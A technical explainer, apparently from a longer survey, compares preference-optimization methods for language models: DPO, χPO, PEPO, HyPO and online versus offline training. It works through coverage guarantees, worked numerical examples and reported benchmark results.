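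Under a guarantee based on single-policy coverage, the learner will do nearly as well as any comparison policy, given enough data for that policy's coverage coefficient. The data therefore need to cover only one good policy for the learner to do well. Since the reference has a coefficient of 1, the guarantee also ensures that training will not make the model much worse than it was at the start.

A guarantee based on all-policy coverage requires data in proportion to the largest coverage coefficient of any policy the learner might choose. The data must cover even bad policies, because the learner could mistake one of them for the best. According to earlier theoretical work that Huang and colleagues cite, guarantees for DPO and ordinary RLHF depend on this kind of coverage.

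Single-policy guarantees usually rely on pessimism, which means judging each policy by the worst reward function that the data still allow. In the example, the safe response is worth 0.5 under both reward functions, while each rare response is worth 0 under one of them. A pessimistic learner therefore chooses the safe response and earns 0.5. This avoids mistaking the bad rare response for the good one, but gives up the chance of finding the good one.

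Searching through every reward function that fits the data isn't feasible for language models, so earlier pessimistic methods were limited to simple policies or impractical to run. Huang and colleagues replace the search with a penalty on poor coverage.

### From a new penalty to a new link function

$\chi$PO adds a penalty on the $\chi^2$-divergence, which equals $(C^\pi-1)/2$, to the usual KL penalty. At $\beta=0.1$, moving from the reference policy to the DPO policy raises the learned reward by 0.67 and the KL penalty by 0.26. It also raises the $\chi^2$ penalty by 0.83, which is more than the gain in reward.

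Write $t=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The two penalties together are the average over the reference of

$$f(t) = \tfrac12(t-1)^2 + t\log t, \qquad f'(t) = t + \log t$$

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective. The quantity $r-\beta f'(t)$ must therefore be the same for every response to a prompt, which gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,(t + \log t) + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

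The rest of the derivation follows DPO. The unknown term cancels within each pair, leaving DPO's loss with $t+\log t$ in place of $\log t$. The full method also clips each margin to the range that the true rewards allow.

The KL term can't be dropped, because under a pure $\chi^2$ penalty $f'(t)$ is finite at $t=0$. The optimal policy may then give some responses zero probability, and the equation above fails for those responses. The KL term prevents this by adding a logarithm to $f'(t)$, which falls without limit as $t$ approaches zero. The term's weight can be reduced to any positive fraction without changing the form of the guarantee.

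To solve the four-response example, we look for a constant $c$ such that the ratios given by $t+\log t = r/\beta - c$ produce probabilities that sum to one. This gives $c\approx3.18$. The ratio is then 1.45 for the safe response, 5.17 for the bad one and 0.04 for the other two:

| | Reference | DPO | $\chi$PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 6.3% | 72.3% |
| Good | 5% | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| Bad | 5% | 93.7% | 25.9% |
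| Filler | 40% | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| Average true reward | 0.30 | 0.032 | 0.364 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 2.61 nats | 0.63 nats |
| Coverage coefficient | 1 | 17.5 | 2.4 |

$\chi$PO still makes the bad response five times as likely as before, but it does better than the reference because it also moves probability from the filler to the safe response.

The methods differ in how much reward it takes to raise a probability. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO makes a response ten times as likely if its learned reward is 0.23 higher than that of a response whose probability is unchanged. $\chi$PO requires a gap of 1.13. For a hundredfold increase, the gap is 0.46 for DPO and 10.4 for $\chi$PO. The two methods are much closer for decreases, because $\log t$ dominates when $t$ is small.

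This puts a much lower ceiling on drift. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R$. At least one response must have a ratio of at most 1, and so a value of $t+\log t$ of at most 1. No other response can exceed that value by more than $R/\beta$. Under $\chi$PO's optimal policy every ratio is therefore at most $1+R/\beta$, while under DPO's it can approach $e^{R/\beta}$:

| $\beta$, with $R=1$ | $\chi$PO, $1+R/\beta$ | DPO, $e^{R/\beta}$ |
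|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 22,026 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 485 million |

For 1,000 comparisons instead of ten, Huang and colleagues set the reference probability of each rare response to 0.05%, which still leaves about a one-in-seven chance that neither appears in the data. If the learner again picks the wrong reward function, DPO at $\beta=0.05$ produces the bad response 96% of the time. $\chi$PO produces it at most about 1% of the time (21 times 0.05%).

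### Could a larger β rescue DPO?

Comparing the methods at the same $\beta$ is unfair to DPO, because $\chi$PO has an additional penalty. With ten comparisons and the best $\beta$ for each method, DPO earns 0.34 at $\beta\approx0.56$ and $\chi$PO earns 0.37 at $\beta\approx0.14$. With 10,000 comparisons, DPO earns 0.49 at $\beta\approx0.11$, close to the safe response's 0.5. The one-prompt example therefore shows that DPO is fragile when $\beta$ is small, but not that it fails at every $\beta$.

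Huang and colleagues close this gap by adding a second prompt, where the safe response has a small reward, about 0.15 with ten comparisons and less with more, and all other responses have zero reward. A $\beta$ large enough to protect the policy on the first prompt now makes it barely favor the safe response on the second. They prove that at every $\beta$, DPO can fall short of the safe policy by an amount of order $1/\log n$ or more with a probability of at least 6%, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. $\chi$PO's shortfall is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. Halving $1/\sqrt n$ takes four times as many comparisons, but halving $1/\log n$ requires squaring $n$, for instance from 1,000 comparisons to a million.

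### The theorem and its assumptions

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy and $\hat\pi$ the policy that $\chi$PO returns. The main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every comparison policy $\pi^\dagger$ at once and up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi^\dagger)-J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\dagger}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; \beta\, C^{\pi^\dagger} \;+\; \frac{V^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta\, n}$$

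Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent, and $V$ is a limit on differences in implicit reward. The middle term is the performance lost to caution, which grows with $\beta$, and the last term is the performance lost to over-optimization, which shrinks as $\beta$ grows. With the best $\beta$ for a given comparison policy, both are no larger than the first term. That $\beta$ depends on $C^{\pi^\dagger}$, which developers don't know. If they choose $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ instead, the guarantee still holds, but with $C^{\pi^\dagger}$ in place of its square root.

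The over-optimization term stays small because the $\chi^2$ penalty grows faster than the error in the learned reward. If $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error on reference samples, the learned reward overstates a policy's value by at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, while the penalty is about $\beta C/2$. The difference $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}-\beta C/2$ never exceeds $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$, however far the policy drifts. A KL penalty does not give such a bound, because $\sqrt{C}$ can grow exponentially while KL divergence grows linearly.

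The theorem depends on four assumptions:

- The reference policy generated both responses in every pair.
- The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards between 0 and $R$.
- The model can represent the optimal policy under the combined penalty.
- For every policy the model can represent, and every two responses to a prompt, the implicit rewards differ by at most $V$.

The last assumption is the one language models are least likely to satisfy. If training raises the probability of the earlier response from one in a million under the reference to 99.8%, its implicit reward under $\chi$PO at $\beta=0.1$ is about 100,000, which violates the assumption. But $\chi$PO's loss, like DPO's, is computed only on responses in the data, and clipping the margins of those pairs does not affect this response. Huang and colleagues suggest in the main text that developers can control $V$ by clipping,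 but concede in an appendix that enforcing the assumption would require checking all pairs of responses for every policy. $\chi$PO thus strongly discourages exploiting an overrated response, but its loss does not prevent probability from shifting to unseen responses through shared parameters.

The paper also analyses a version of RLHF that fits a separate reward model and then optimizes the policy against it with the $\chi^2$ penalty. This version does not need $V$, because developers can limit the range of an explicit reward model directly.

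The bound is also far too loose to use for deciding how many comparisons to collect. The factor $e^{4R}$ is about 55 at $R=1$ and about 485 million at $R=5$, and $|\Pi|$ is extremely large for a neural network. The theorem does establish that the amount of data required depends on the coverage of the policy one hopes to match, not on that of the worst available policy.

Without the Bradley-Terry assumption, even that is impossible. If preferences may be circular, the natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues construct two situations in which the data cover such a policy well, yet every algorithm misses the goal by a fixed amount in at least one of them, no matter how many comparisons it has. The learner also needs information about the policies that this policy is compared with.

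### χPO on summaries

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on TL;DR with Pythia 1B. GPT-4o judged each model's summaries of 512 posts against the summaries in the dataset, and the researchers averaged the win rates over three random seeds:

| $\beta$ | Epochs | DPO | $\chi$PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
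| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

After one epoch at the larger $\beta$, a standard setting for DPO, the two methods performed similarly. DPO peaked after about half an epoch and then declined, while $\chi$PO improved until the second epoch and levelled off. At the smaller $\beta$, only DPO collapsed. $\chi$PO's win rate still fell by eight points between two and four epochs at $\beta=0.05$.

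Most of these runs used a modified version of the theorem's method. Large ratios made training unstable, so the researchers used the link function $t^{a}+\gamma\log t$ and searched over two values each of $a$ and $\gamma$. According to their table of settings, only the two-epoch run at $\beta=0.05$ used the theorem's $t+\log t$. The others used $t^{1/4}$, a weaker penalty with a slower guarantee. DPO had no equivalent parameters to tune. The extra tuning could account for a point or two of win rate, but not for the gap between 0.5% and 51.6%.

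At the same $\beta$, $\chi$PO also stayed much closer to the reference in KL divergence, so some of its stability may come simply from a stronger restraint. A comparison at equal KL divergence would show how much. $\chi$PO also avoided the late decline in Nguyen and colleagues' later replication.

### Does a supervised loss achieve the same thing?

A simpler remedy is to add a supervised fine-tuning loss on responses in the data. Liu and colleagues argued in 2024 that this implements pessimism, but Huang and colleagues dispute it. Both start from the same pessimistic objective, which selects the policy with the highest worst-case value relative to some base responses. The worst case is taken over reward functions that fit the preference data well.

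To turn this into a usable loss, Liu and colleagues reverse the order. They first find the best policy for each reward function, then select the reward function that combines a good fit with a low value for its best policy. For a reward function $r$ with optimal policy $\pi_r$, that value is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{base}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_r\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{base}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

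The right-hand side is, up to a constant, a supervised loss on the base responses. Adding it to the DPO loss penalizes reward functions under which the policy could gain a lot of reward by moving probability away from the base responses. If the reference model generated those responses, the term is the same as the forward KL penalty of Fisch and colleagues.

Reversing the order is harmless if the set of reward functions is convex, meaning that the average of any two members is also a member. The set in the four-response example is not convex. Its two reward functions are mirror images, so their optimal policies have the same supervised loss. The extra term therefore cannot break the tie, and the learner may still choose the policy that gives the bad response 94% of the time.

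The average of the two reward functions gives 0.5 to the safe response and to both rare ones. It fits the data as well as they do, but its optimal policy has a predicted gain of only 0.15 after the KL penalty, compared with 0.41 for each of theirs. If this average is added to the class, a supervised term of any strength selects it. The resulting policy gives the safe response 83% of the time and each rare response 8% of the time, and earns a reward of 0.50. With a convex class, the supervised loss therefore does better than $\chi$PO in this example.

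The reward functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent don't form a convex set, so Huang and colleagues are right that the proof does not cover language models. It is less clear whether this matters in practice, because a class with two members is about as far from convex as possible, while a large network may come close to representing the average of two of its reward functions.

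Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, extend Liu and colleagues' argument to noisy labels and a length penalty. Their theorem still assumes a convex set of reward functions, so it doesn't answer the objection. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on a dataset of about 7,000 pairs and measured win rates against GPT-4, adjusted for length:

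| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 4.92% |
| DPO | 6.29% |
| DPO with a supervised loss | 5.50% |
| DPO with a correction for noisy labels | 7.04% |
| DPO with a length penalty | 7.30% |
| All three additions | 7.61% |

The supervised loss alone lowered the win rate by less than a point, which may be due to chance. In other experiments, adding it did not prevent the late decline in Nguyen and colleagues' summary runs, but it did stop the loss of refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment. A supervised loss keeps chosen responses likely, so it helps most when training would otherwise make them unlikely.

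### When another model wrote the data

$\chi$PO uses the ratio to the reference model to measure how well the data cover a response. This measure can be badly wrong if models other than the reference wrote the responses. Barla and colleagues give an example with three responses, the second of which is best. The responses make up 4%, 93% and 3% of the data, so the best one is also by far the best covered. But the reference model produces each of the first two only 0.025% of the time, and the third almost always.

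A policy that always gives the best response has a coverage coefficient of 1.08 relative to the data and 4,000 relative to the reference. $\chi$PO therefore penalizes the best response as if the data barely covered it, and ends up favoring a poor one. More data would not help, because $\chi$PO limits how far a response's probability can rise above its probability under the reference. The best response's average reward is only 0.5 higher than the others', and the experiment used $\beta=0.001$. Even if $\chi$PO learned those averages exactly, it could make the best response at most 501 times as likely as under the reference, a probability of about 12.5%. When the reference matched the data, $\chi$PO worked well and outperformed DPO.

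Barla and colleagues' own method, PEPO, avoids this problem because it estimates uncertainty from disagreement between its policies. Each of the $L$ policies trains on its own part of the data with a DPO loss that demands slightly smaller margins, and the worst-case rule takes the lowest probability that any of them gives to a response:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{PEPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \min_{\ell=1,\dots,L} \pi_\ell(y\mid x)$$

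The exact rule also adjusts each policy's probabilities by a factor that depends on the prompt, to put the implicit rewards on a common scale.

Suppose two policies break the tie in the four-response example in opposite ways. One gives the bad response 94% of the time and the other gives the good response 94% of the time, but both give the safe response 6.3% of the time. PEPO takes the lower of the two probabilities for each response, which is 6.3% for the safe response, 0.03% for the filler, and 0.004% each for the good and bad responses. After rescaling, PEPO gives the safe response 99.3% of the time and earns 0.50. If both policies had broken the tie the same way, taking the minimum would have changed nothing.

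The theorem therefore requires enough policies to make such agreement unlikely, setting $L$ at $3.5\log(|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2/\delta)$ for $|\mathcal X|$ prompts and $|\mathcal A|$ responses. PEPO then has a guarantee based on the coverage of a single policy, measured against the unknown source of the data. The proof covers only the tabular case, and the amount of data required grows with $|\mathcal A|^2$.

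Even for one prompt, four responses and $\delta=0.05$, the formula requires 21 policies. For the roughly $10^{141}$ possible 30-token summaries of a post, it requires more than 2,000, and the data requirement is impossible to meet in practice. Barla and colleagues used two to four policies. The theorem motivates their method but does not explain its success with language models. They name a guarantee for general policies and unknown data sources as the most important open problem.

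### PEPO's results and sampling cost

Barla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and two 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Mistral, on UltraFeedback. They measured each trained model's win rate against its starting model on AlpacaEval 2, with Llama-3-70B as the judge. With all three models, DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and stayed level. PEPO used three policies for Llama and two for the others. Using more policies made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each policy had less data to learn from. They report that PEPO also performed well with Yi-34B.

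| Win rate at each method's best epoch | PEPO | $\chi$PO | DPO with a supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is probably not due to the choice of prompts. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers tuned the number of policies for PEPO while using fixed settings for the other methods. With three policies, each also takes only a third as many training steps per epoch as the DPO run, which could by itself delay over-optimization and explain the flat curves.

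Combining several models may also help even without pessimism. In one variant, Barla and colleagues replaced the minimum with the average probability minus $\eta$ times the standard deviation across policies. The theoretical value is $\eta=\sqrt{L-1}$, or about 1.4 with three policies, but 0.1 worked better, and at 0.1 the rule is close to a plain average.

The worst-case rule also makes it harder to generate answers. Rescaling the probabilities would require a sum over all possible responses, so PEPO uses rejection sampling. It draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the response's lowest probability under any policy divided by its probability under the policy it was drawn from. In the four-response example, it would accept 6.4% of draws. With the language models, the acceptance rate fell towards zero as the policies diverged during training. The sampler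 then often reached its limit of about 16 attempts per answer, and one evaluation on AlpacaEval 2 took about 80 hours on an A100 GPU.

For most experiments, Barla and colleagues therefore applied the minimum to each token's probability, which requires summing only over the vocabulary. This cut evaluation time to 1.25 hours, with win rates close to those of rejection sampling. Every policy must still process every token, so generation remains slower than with DPO. Memory is less of a problem because the policies share one frozen model and differ only in small adapters that add about 0.5% to 1.5% to its parameter count. PEPO produces a sampling procedure rather than a single set of weights that developers could train further, so it suits only the last step of training.

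## Offline against online training with the same preferences

Most of the remedies so far change the loss and keep the dataset fixed. In online training, researchers keep the same loss but train on responses that the policy generates as it learns. If the loss alone caused over-optimization, switching to online training would make little difference.

Online training generates new responses that need preference labels, and the cheapest way to label them is with a preference model fitted to the original dataset. Online and offline training then draw on the same preferences, so any difference in their results comes from how training uses them.

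### One loss, two sources of responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), who also wrote *Generalized Preference Optimization*, made this comparison with the IPO loss in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They adapted Gao and colleagues' design. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on existing comparisons, treated it as the gold judge, and used it to relabel the training pairs in four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models.

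In the offline runs, the researchers trained the policy on the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, they first fitted a proxy preference model to the same pairs, then used it to judge the policy's fresh responses. The policy and proxy each had 770 million parameters.

This arrangement gave offline training better labels, because they came from the gold judge, while the online labels came from a smaller model that approximated it. The researchers also tuned offline training more, trying three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths. For online training they used one fixed setting, which had been tuned on summaries in earlier work.

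The gold judge compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent. On all four datasets, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, in both online and offline training. Online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and its peak was higher on every dataset. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets.

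Reinforcement learning often benefits from interaction, usually because the environment supplies true rewards. Here, the proxy contained no preference information beyond what was already in the offline pairs. Tang and colleagues therefore tested five possible explanations.

### The same responses in a different order

An online run generates many more responses than a fixed dataset contains, so it may simply cover a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and used them as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the policy starts from the same weights and receives the same updates.

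They then shuffled the pairs. The policy still trained on the same responses and labels, but on some of them long before it would have produced them and on others long after. Shuffling removed most of the advantage over ordinary offline training. Chatbot Arena was a possible exception, where training on the shuffled data did nearly as well as online training.

Broader coverage alone therefore does not explain the gap. Timing also matters, though it need not be exact. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, but more shuffling lowered quality.

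Shuffling also moves some weak responses from early in the run to the end of training, which could do damage. A second explanation, then, is that the responses in offline datasets are too poor. To test this, Tang and colleagues used fully trained online policies to generate both responses in every pair and labelled the pairs with the gold judge. Even after 20,000 steps, offline training on these much better responses produced a policy only slightly better than the starting model.

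They present this as a failure of the theory, which they read as predicting that the trained policy will improve on the policy $\mu$ that wrote the data. The theory promises less than that. IPO's optimum maximizes the win rate against $\mu$ minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Since $\mu$ is itself a candidate, the optimum must win against it at least

$$\tfrac12-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

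of the time. At $\beta=0.1$ this guarantees nothing once $\mu$ is 5 nats from the reference. That the policy barely improved at all still needs an explanation, and theirs is that a strong policy's responses cover very little of the space in which the starting model operates.

Another set of runs supports this. Pairs with one response from the starting model and one from an online policy after 800 steps gave better results than pairs from online policies after 800 and 4,000 steps. The original datasets, whose responses were used to fine-tune the starting model, were also hard to beat. Using responses close to what the policy already writes helped more than using high-quality or strongly contrasting ones.

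### Classification, other losses and larger models

Tang and colleagues also found that separate preference models were better judges than DPO's or IPO's implicit reward. These proxy models agreed with the gold judge on about 70% to 90% of training pairs, while the offline policies, used as classifiers, peaked at about 70%.

But among offline checkpoints, classification accuracy had little correlation with the win rate, as on TL;DR. The online policies classified the stored pairs slightly worse than chance, yet wrote better responses than the offline ones. None of the policies ranked its own samples significantly better than chance. If preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, an optimal policy would rank its own samples almost perfectly, so all of these policies were probably far from optimal.

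The researchers also tried a loss that imitates the winner of each pair and ignores the loser. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets they report for this loss, with Chatbot Arena again the exception. With this loss, though, offline training on the shuffled data matched online training over the range of KL divergence that the runs reached, so coverage explains most of the gap for imitation.

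The order of the data therefore seems to matter most when the loss also lowers the probability of rejected responses. The squeezing effect may explain this, because shuffled data contain many rejected responses that the policy no longer produces. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Increasing the policy size to 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between offline and online training only slowly. The gap between shuffled and online data closed faster on two of the three tasks tested. All the models came from the T5 family, which was already dated in 2024, so the trend may not extend to current models.

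### What goes wrong without fresh samples

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and IPO need broader coverage than RLHF. DPO's guarantee requires a limit on $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for every policy the learner might return, while RLHF needs such a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

Their counterexample has three responses, of which the reference produces only $y_1$ and $y_2$. Suppose the rewards DPO learns for these two are each only 0.01 too low. At $\beta=0.1$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ then each have $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, of their optimal probability. The remaining 9.5% must go to $y_3$, which the reference never produces, so the reverse KL divergence is infinite. If the rewards are 0.1 too low, $y_3$ gets 63% of the probability.

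The example favors DPO, because an error that both responses share does not affect the DPO loss. In a real language model, the divergence would be finite. If the reference produced $y_3$ one time in a million, the policy would still produce this unexamined response 9.5% of the time, but that would add only about 1.1 nats to the divergence.

RLHF avoids the problem if its reward model has bounded outputs, which developers can ensure by clipping or normalizing them. With rewards between $-R'$ and $R'$, the RLHF optimum is at most $2R'/\beta$ nats from the reference model, or 20 nats at $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the same counterexample would apply to RLHF if rewards were unbounded.

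They prove that RLHF's guarantee is never worse than DPO's, but it may still be poor. If a policy has a KL divergence of 20 nats from the reference and gives some response 10% of the time, it could have raised that response's probability by a factor of up to about $e^{200}$. They therefore have to assume that the actual factor is reasonably small. Like Huang and colleagues, they suspect that a KL penalty is too weak to support a guarantee based on the coverage of a single good policy.

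*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the sets of possible solutions. Every policy that exact RLHF can produce also minimizes the DPO loss, but exact RLHF cannot produce every policy that minimizes the DPO loss. In the paper's example, the reference model gives three responses probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the only preference label ranks $y_1$ above $y_2$. RLHF produces (1, 0, 0), while DPO may produce either that or (0.1, 0, 0.9). Song and colleagues object that a pair whose labels always agree implies an infinite difference in reward, and their own example does not require an infinite difference.

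Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. DPO raised the probability of one response that was not in the data, from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model for PPO also overrated unseen responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. That outcome is not guaranteed, because in the earlier four-response example the exact RLHF optimum would favour the overrated response, as DPO's did.

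PPO beat DPO in all of Xu and colleagues' language-model experiments, which ranged from dialogue to programming. Their best-known result is on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, where PPO scored 22.4% and AlphaCode, an older 41-billion-parameter system, scored 16.4%, with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 attempts. This difference does not measure the gap between PPO and DPO.

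They also found that PPO's success depended on large batches, normalized advantages (how much better a response was than expected) and a slowly updated reference model. Poorly tuned PPO may be one reason DPO had led academic benchmarks. DPO improved when they reduced the mismatch between the model's outputs and the preference data.

Responses outside the data can also be the best ones. Song and colleagues describe three responses by two features: $y_1=(1,0)$, $y_2=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $y_3=(0,1)$. The policy starts out uniform, and its logits are weighted sums of the features. Suppose the data contain only comparisons in which $y_2$ is preferred to $y_1$. Training then shifts weight from the first feature to the second, which raises the logit of $y_3$ most. Once the logit of $y_1$ has fallen by 2 and that of $y_3$ has risen by 2, the three responses have probabilities of 1.6%, 11.7% and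 86.7%, respectively.

Both compared responses have lost probability to $y_3$. This is the right generalization if $y_3$ is the best response and a serious failure if it is the worst, but the stored pairs cannot show which is true. An online run would soon sample $y_3$ and have it judged.

### A KL penalty on unlabelled samples

Fresh samples allow two separate corrections: a judge can label them, and training can measure KL divergence on them. Song and colleagues tested the second without the first. Their method, HyPO (Hybrid Preference Optimization), keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs and adds a KL penalty on responses that the current policy generates:

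$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

It needs no reward model and no new labels. On TL;DR, after one epoch and averaged over three random seeds, GPT-4's judgments were:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 nats |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 nats |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 nats |
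| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 nats |

HyPO also kept the KL divergence lower than DPO did over five epochs, but the paper reports only the drift for those runs, not the quality of the summaries. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback, HyPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 28.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

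These results show that a true KL penalty helps a DPO run of a given length, but not that it raises the best quality available at a given distance from the reference model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping, so a DPO run stopped at 27 nats might have done as well as HyPO. HyPO's win rates were also lower than published results for PPO in a similar setup, so the labels on fresh samples probably help too.

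### How fresh the responses need to be

Generating new responses at every training step is slow. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is necessary. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on responses from a copy of the model, and varied the number of training steps between updates to the copy. Offline training never updates the copy, online training updates it after every step, and they call the settings in between semi-online.

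A program checked the answers to math problems. For general instructions, an existing reward model scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a preference pair.

| Method | Steps between updates | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4% | 21.3% |
| Offline DPO | never updated | 53.7% | 38.3% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | – |
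| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 59.4% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 60.7% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 60.1% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 55.0% |

The win rates are adjusted for length and use GPT-4o as the judge. Semi-online training did as well as fully online training, and both did much better than offline training. This agrees with the mild shuffling results in Tang and colleagues' experiments, and suggests that responses can be somewhat out of date as long as they do not all come from the starting model. Online DPO matched or slightly beat GRPO on most measures, so DPO's loss was not a disadvantage.

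The instruction runs are the cleaner comparison because the reference model stayed fixed in every setting. In the math runs, Lanchantin and colleagues also updated the reference model in the semi-online and online settings but not offline, so two things changed at once. They compare final scores, not quality at equal KL divergence, so some of the difference may come from how far each policy moved.

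Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical account of these gains in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They track how well the policy's own samples cover the target policy during training. As coverage improves, each round of training makes the next one more informative. Suppose the target gives response A half the time, but the starting policy gives it 1% of the time. Among 1,000 pairs from the starting policy, about 20 compare A with something else. If training on those pairs raises A to 20%, the next 1,000 pairs contain about 320 such comparisons.

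Let $C$ measure how poorly the starting policy covers the target, and let $\varepsilon$ be the error the developers will accept. In the worst case, any offline learner needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. Kim and colleagues give $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for online DPO with large enough batches. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the factors multiplying $C$ are 10,000 and 4.6. Noisy labels alone require on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, however well the samples cover the target, so the logarithm can describe only the additional comparisons that poor coverage requires.

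The proof covers policies whose logits are linear in a set of features, and it assumes that an annotator with the true preferences judges every new batch. This annotator supplies new information, which the frozen proxy in Tang and colleagues' experiments could not do. The theory therefore explains the benefit of collecting new labels better than the benefit of reusing old ones. Kim and colleagues also construct a sampling scheme that developers can compute before training and that converges in two rounds. In their analysis, the results depend on which responses are compared, and sampling from the current policy is one way to get useful responses.

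### Fresh samples or a separate preference model

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) questioned whether fresh samples explain all of the advantage of online training. They studied iterative DPO, in which developers repeatedly generate a large set of new responses, label them with a preference model and train on them. They used the HH dialogues, Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, a gold reward model based on Mistral-7B, and three rounds of training.

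Iterative DPO beat offline DPO at both sizes. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model fitted to the original pairs cannot add information to them. They accept that fresh samples probably explain part of the improvement, and suggest that a separate preference model explains another part. Their explicit preference model started from the same checkpoint as the policy, with one extra layer that outputs a reward. It estimated the gold model's preference probabilities more closely than DPO's implicit reward did, and picked the better of two generated responses more often.

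Their formula for the implicit probability, as printed, omits $\beta$. If they computed it that way, a gap of 10 nats would count as a 99.995% preference, whereas DPO at $\beta=0.1$ predicts 73%, and the implicit model would look far too confident. The accuracy comparison does not depend on $\beta$, and it agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that proxies classify better than policies.

To use this advantage offline, they fit an explicit preference model and train the policy on its probabilities for the stored pairs. If $\hat p$ is the estimated probability that one response beats the other and $m$ is the margin between them, the soft-label loss is

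$$-\hat p\,\log\sigma(m) - (1-\hat p)\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

Their method, DP3O, lets developers mix these soft labels with the original ones. They report that it outperforms other offline methods and performs comparably to iterative DPO while taking about 42% less time to train.

Part of this gain may come from soft labels limiting drift, regardless of how accurate the preference model is. Soft labels give each pair a finite best margin, which a single ordinary label does not, so they limit drift much like the reward distillation of Fisch and colleagues.

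Two of the experiments above are also evidence against the explicit model being the main cause. An explicit preference model labeled every pair in Tang and colleagues' shuffled datasets, yet offline training on them improved little. In Lanchantin and colleagues' instruction runs, the same reward model labeled the pairs in every setting, and offline DPO still finished 22 percentage points behind online DPO on AlpacaEval. Neither experiment used soft labels, so labels that give probabilities may help in a way that labels naming only the winner do not.

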